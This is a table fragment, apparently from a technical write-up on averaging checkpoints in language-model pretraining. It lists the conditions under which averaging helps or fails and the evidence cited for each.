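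| Imitating a decay of 1 trillion tokens or more | No gain over real decay | One 30B model, with one type of coefficients |
| Window covers a large share of the run | Worse results, unless the newest checkpoint gets extra weight | Small, short runs by Ousherovitch and Wang |
| Early training with widely spaced checkpoints | Worse results | One 13B model in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* |
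| Data change inside the window | Delayed response to the new data | Calculation only |
| Small test with one sampled answer per question | Most of the noise remains | Calculation only |
| Quantization after averaging | Best coefficients may change | Models of up to 1.3B parameters in experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues |
| Long fine-tuning after averaging | Advantage may disappear | One 1.2B model in Qiao and colleagues' experiments |
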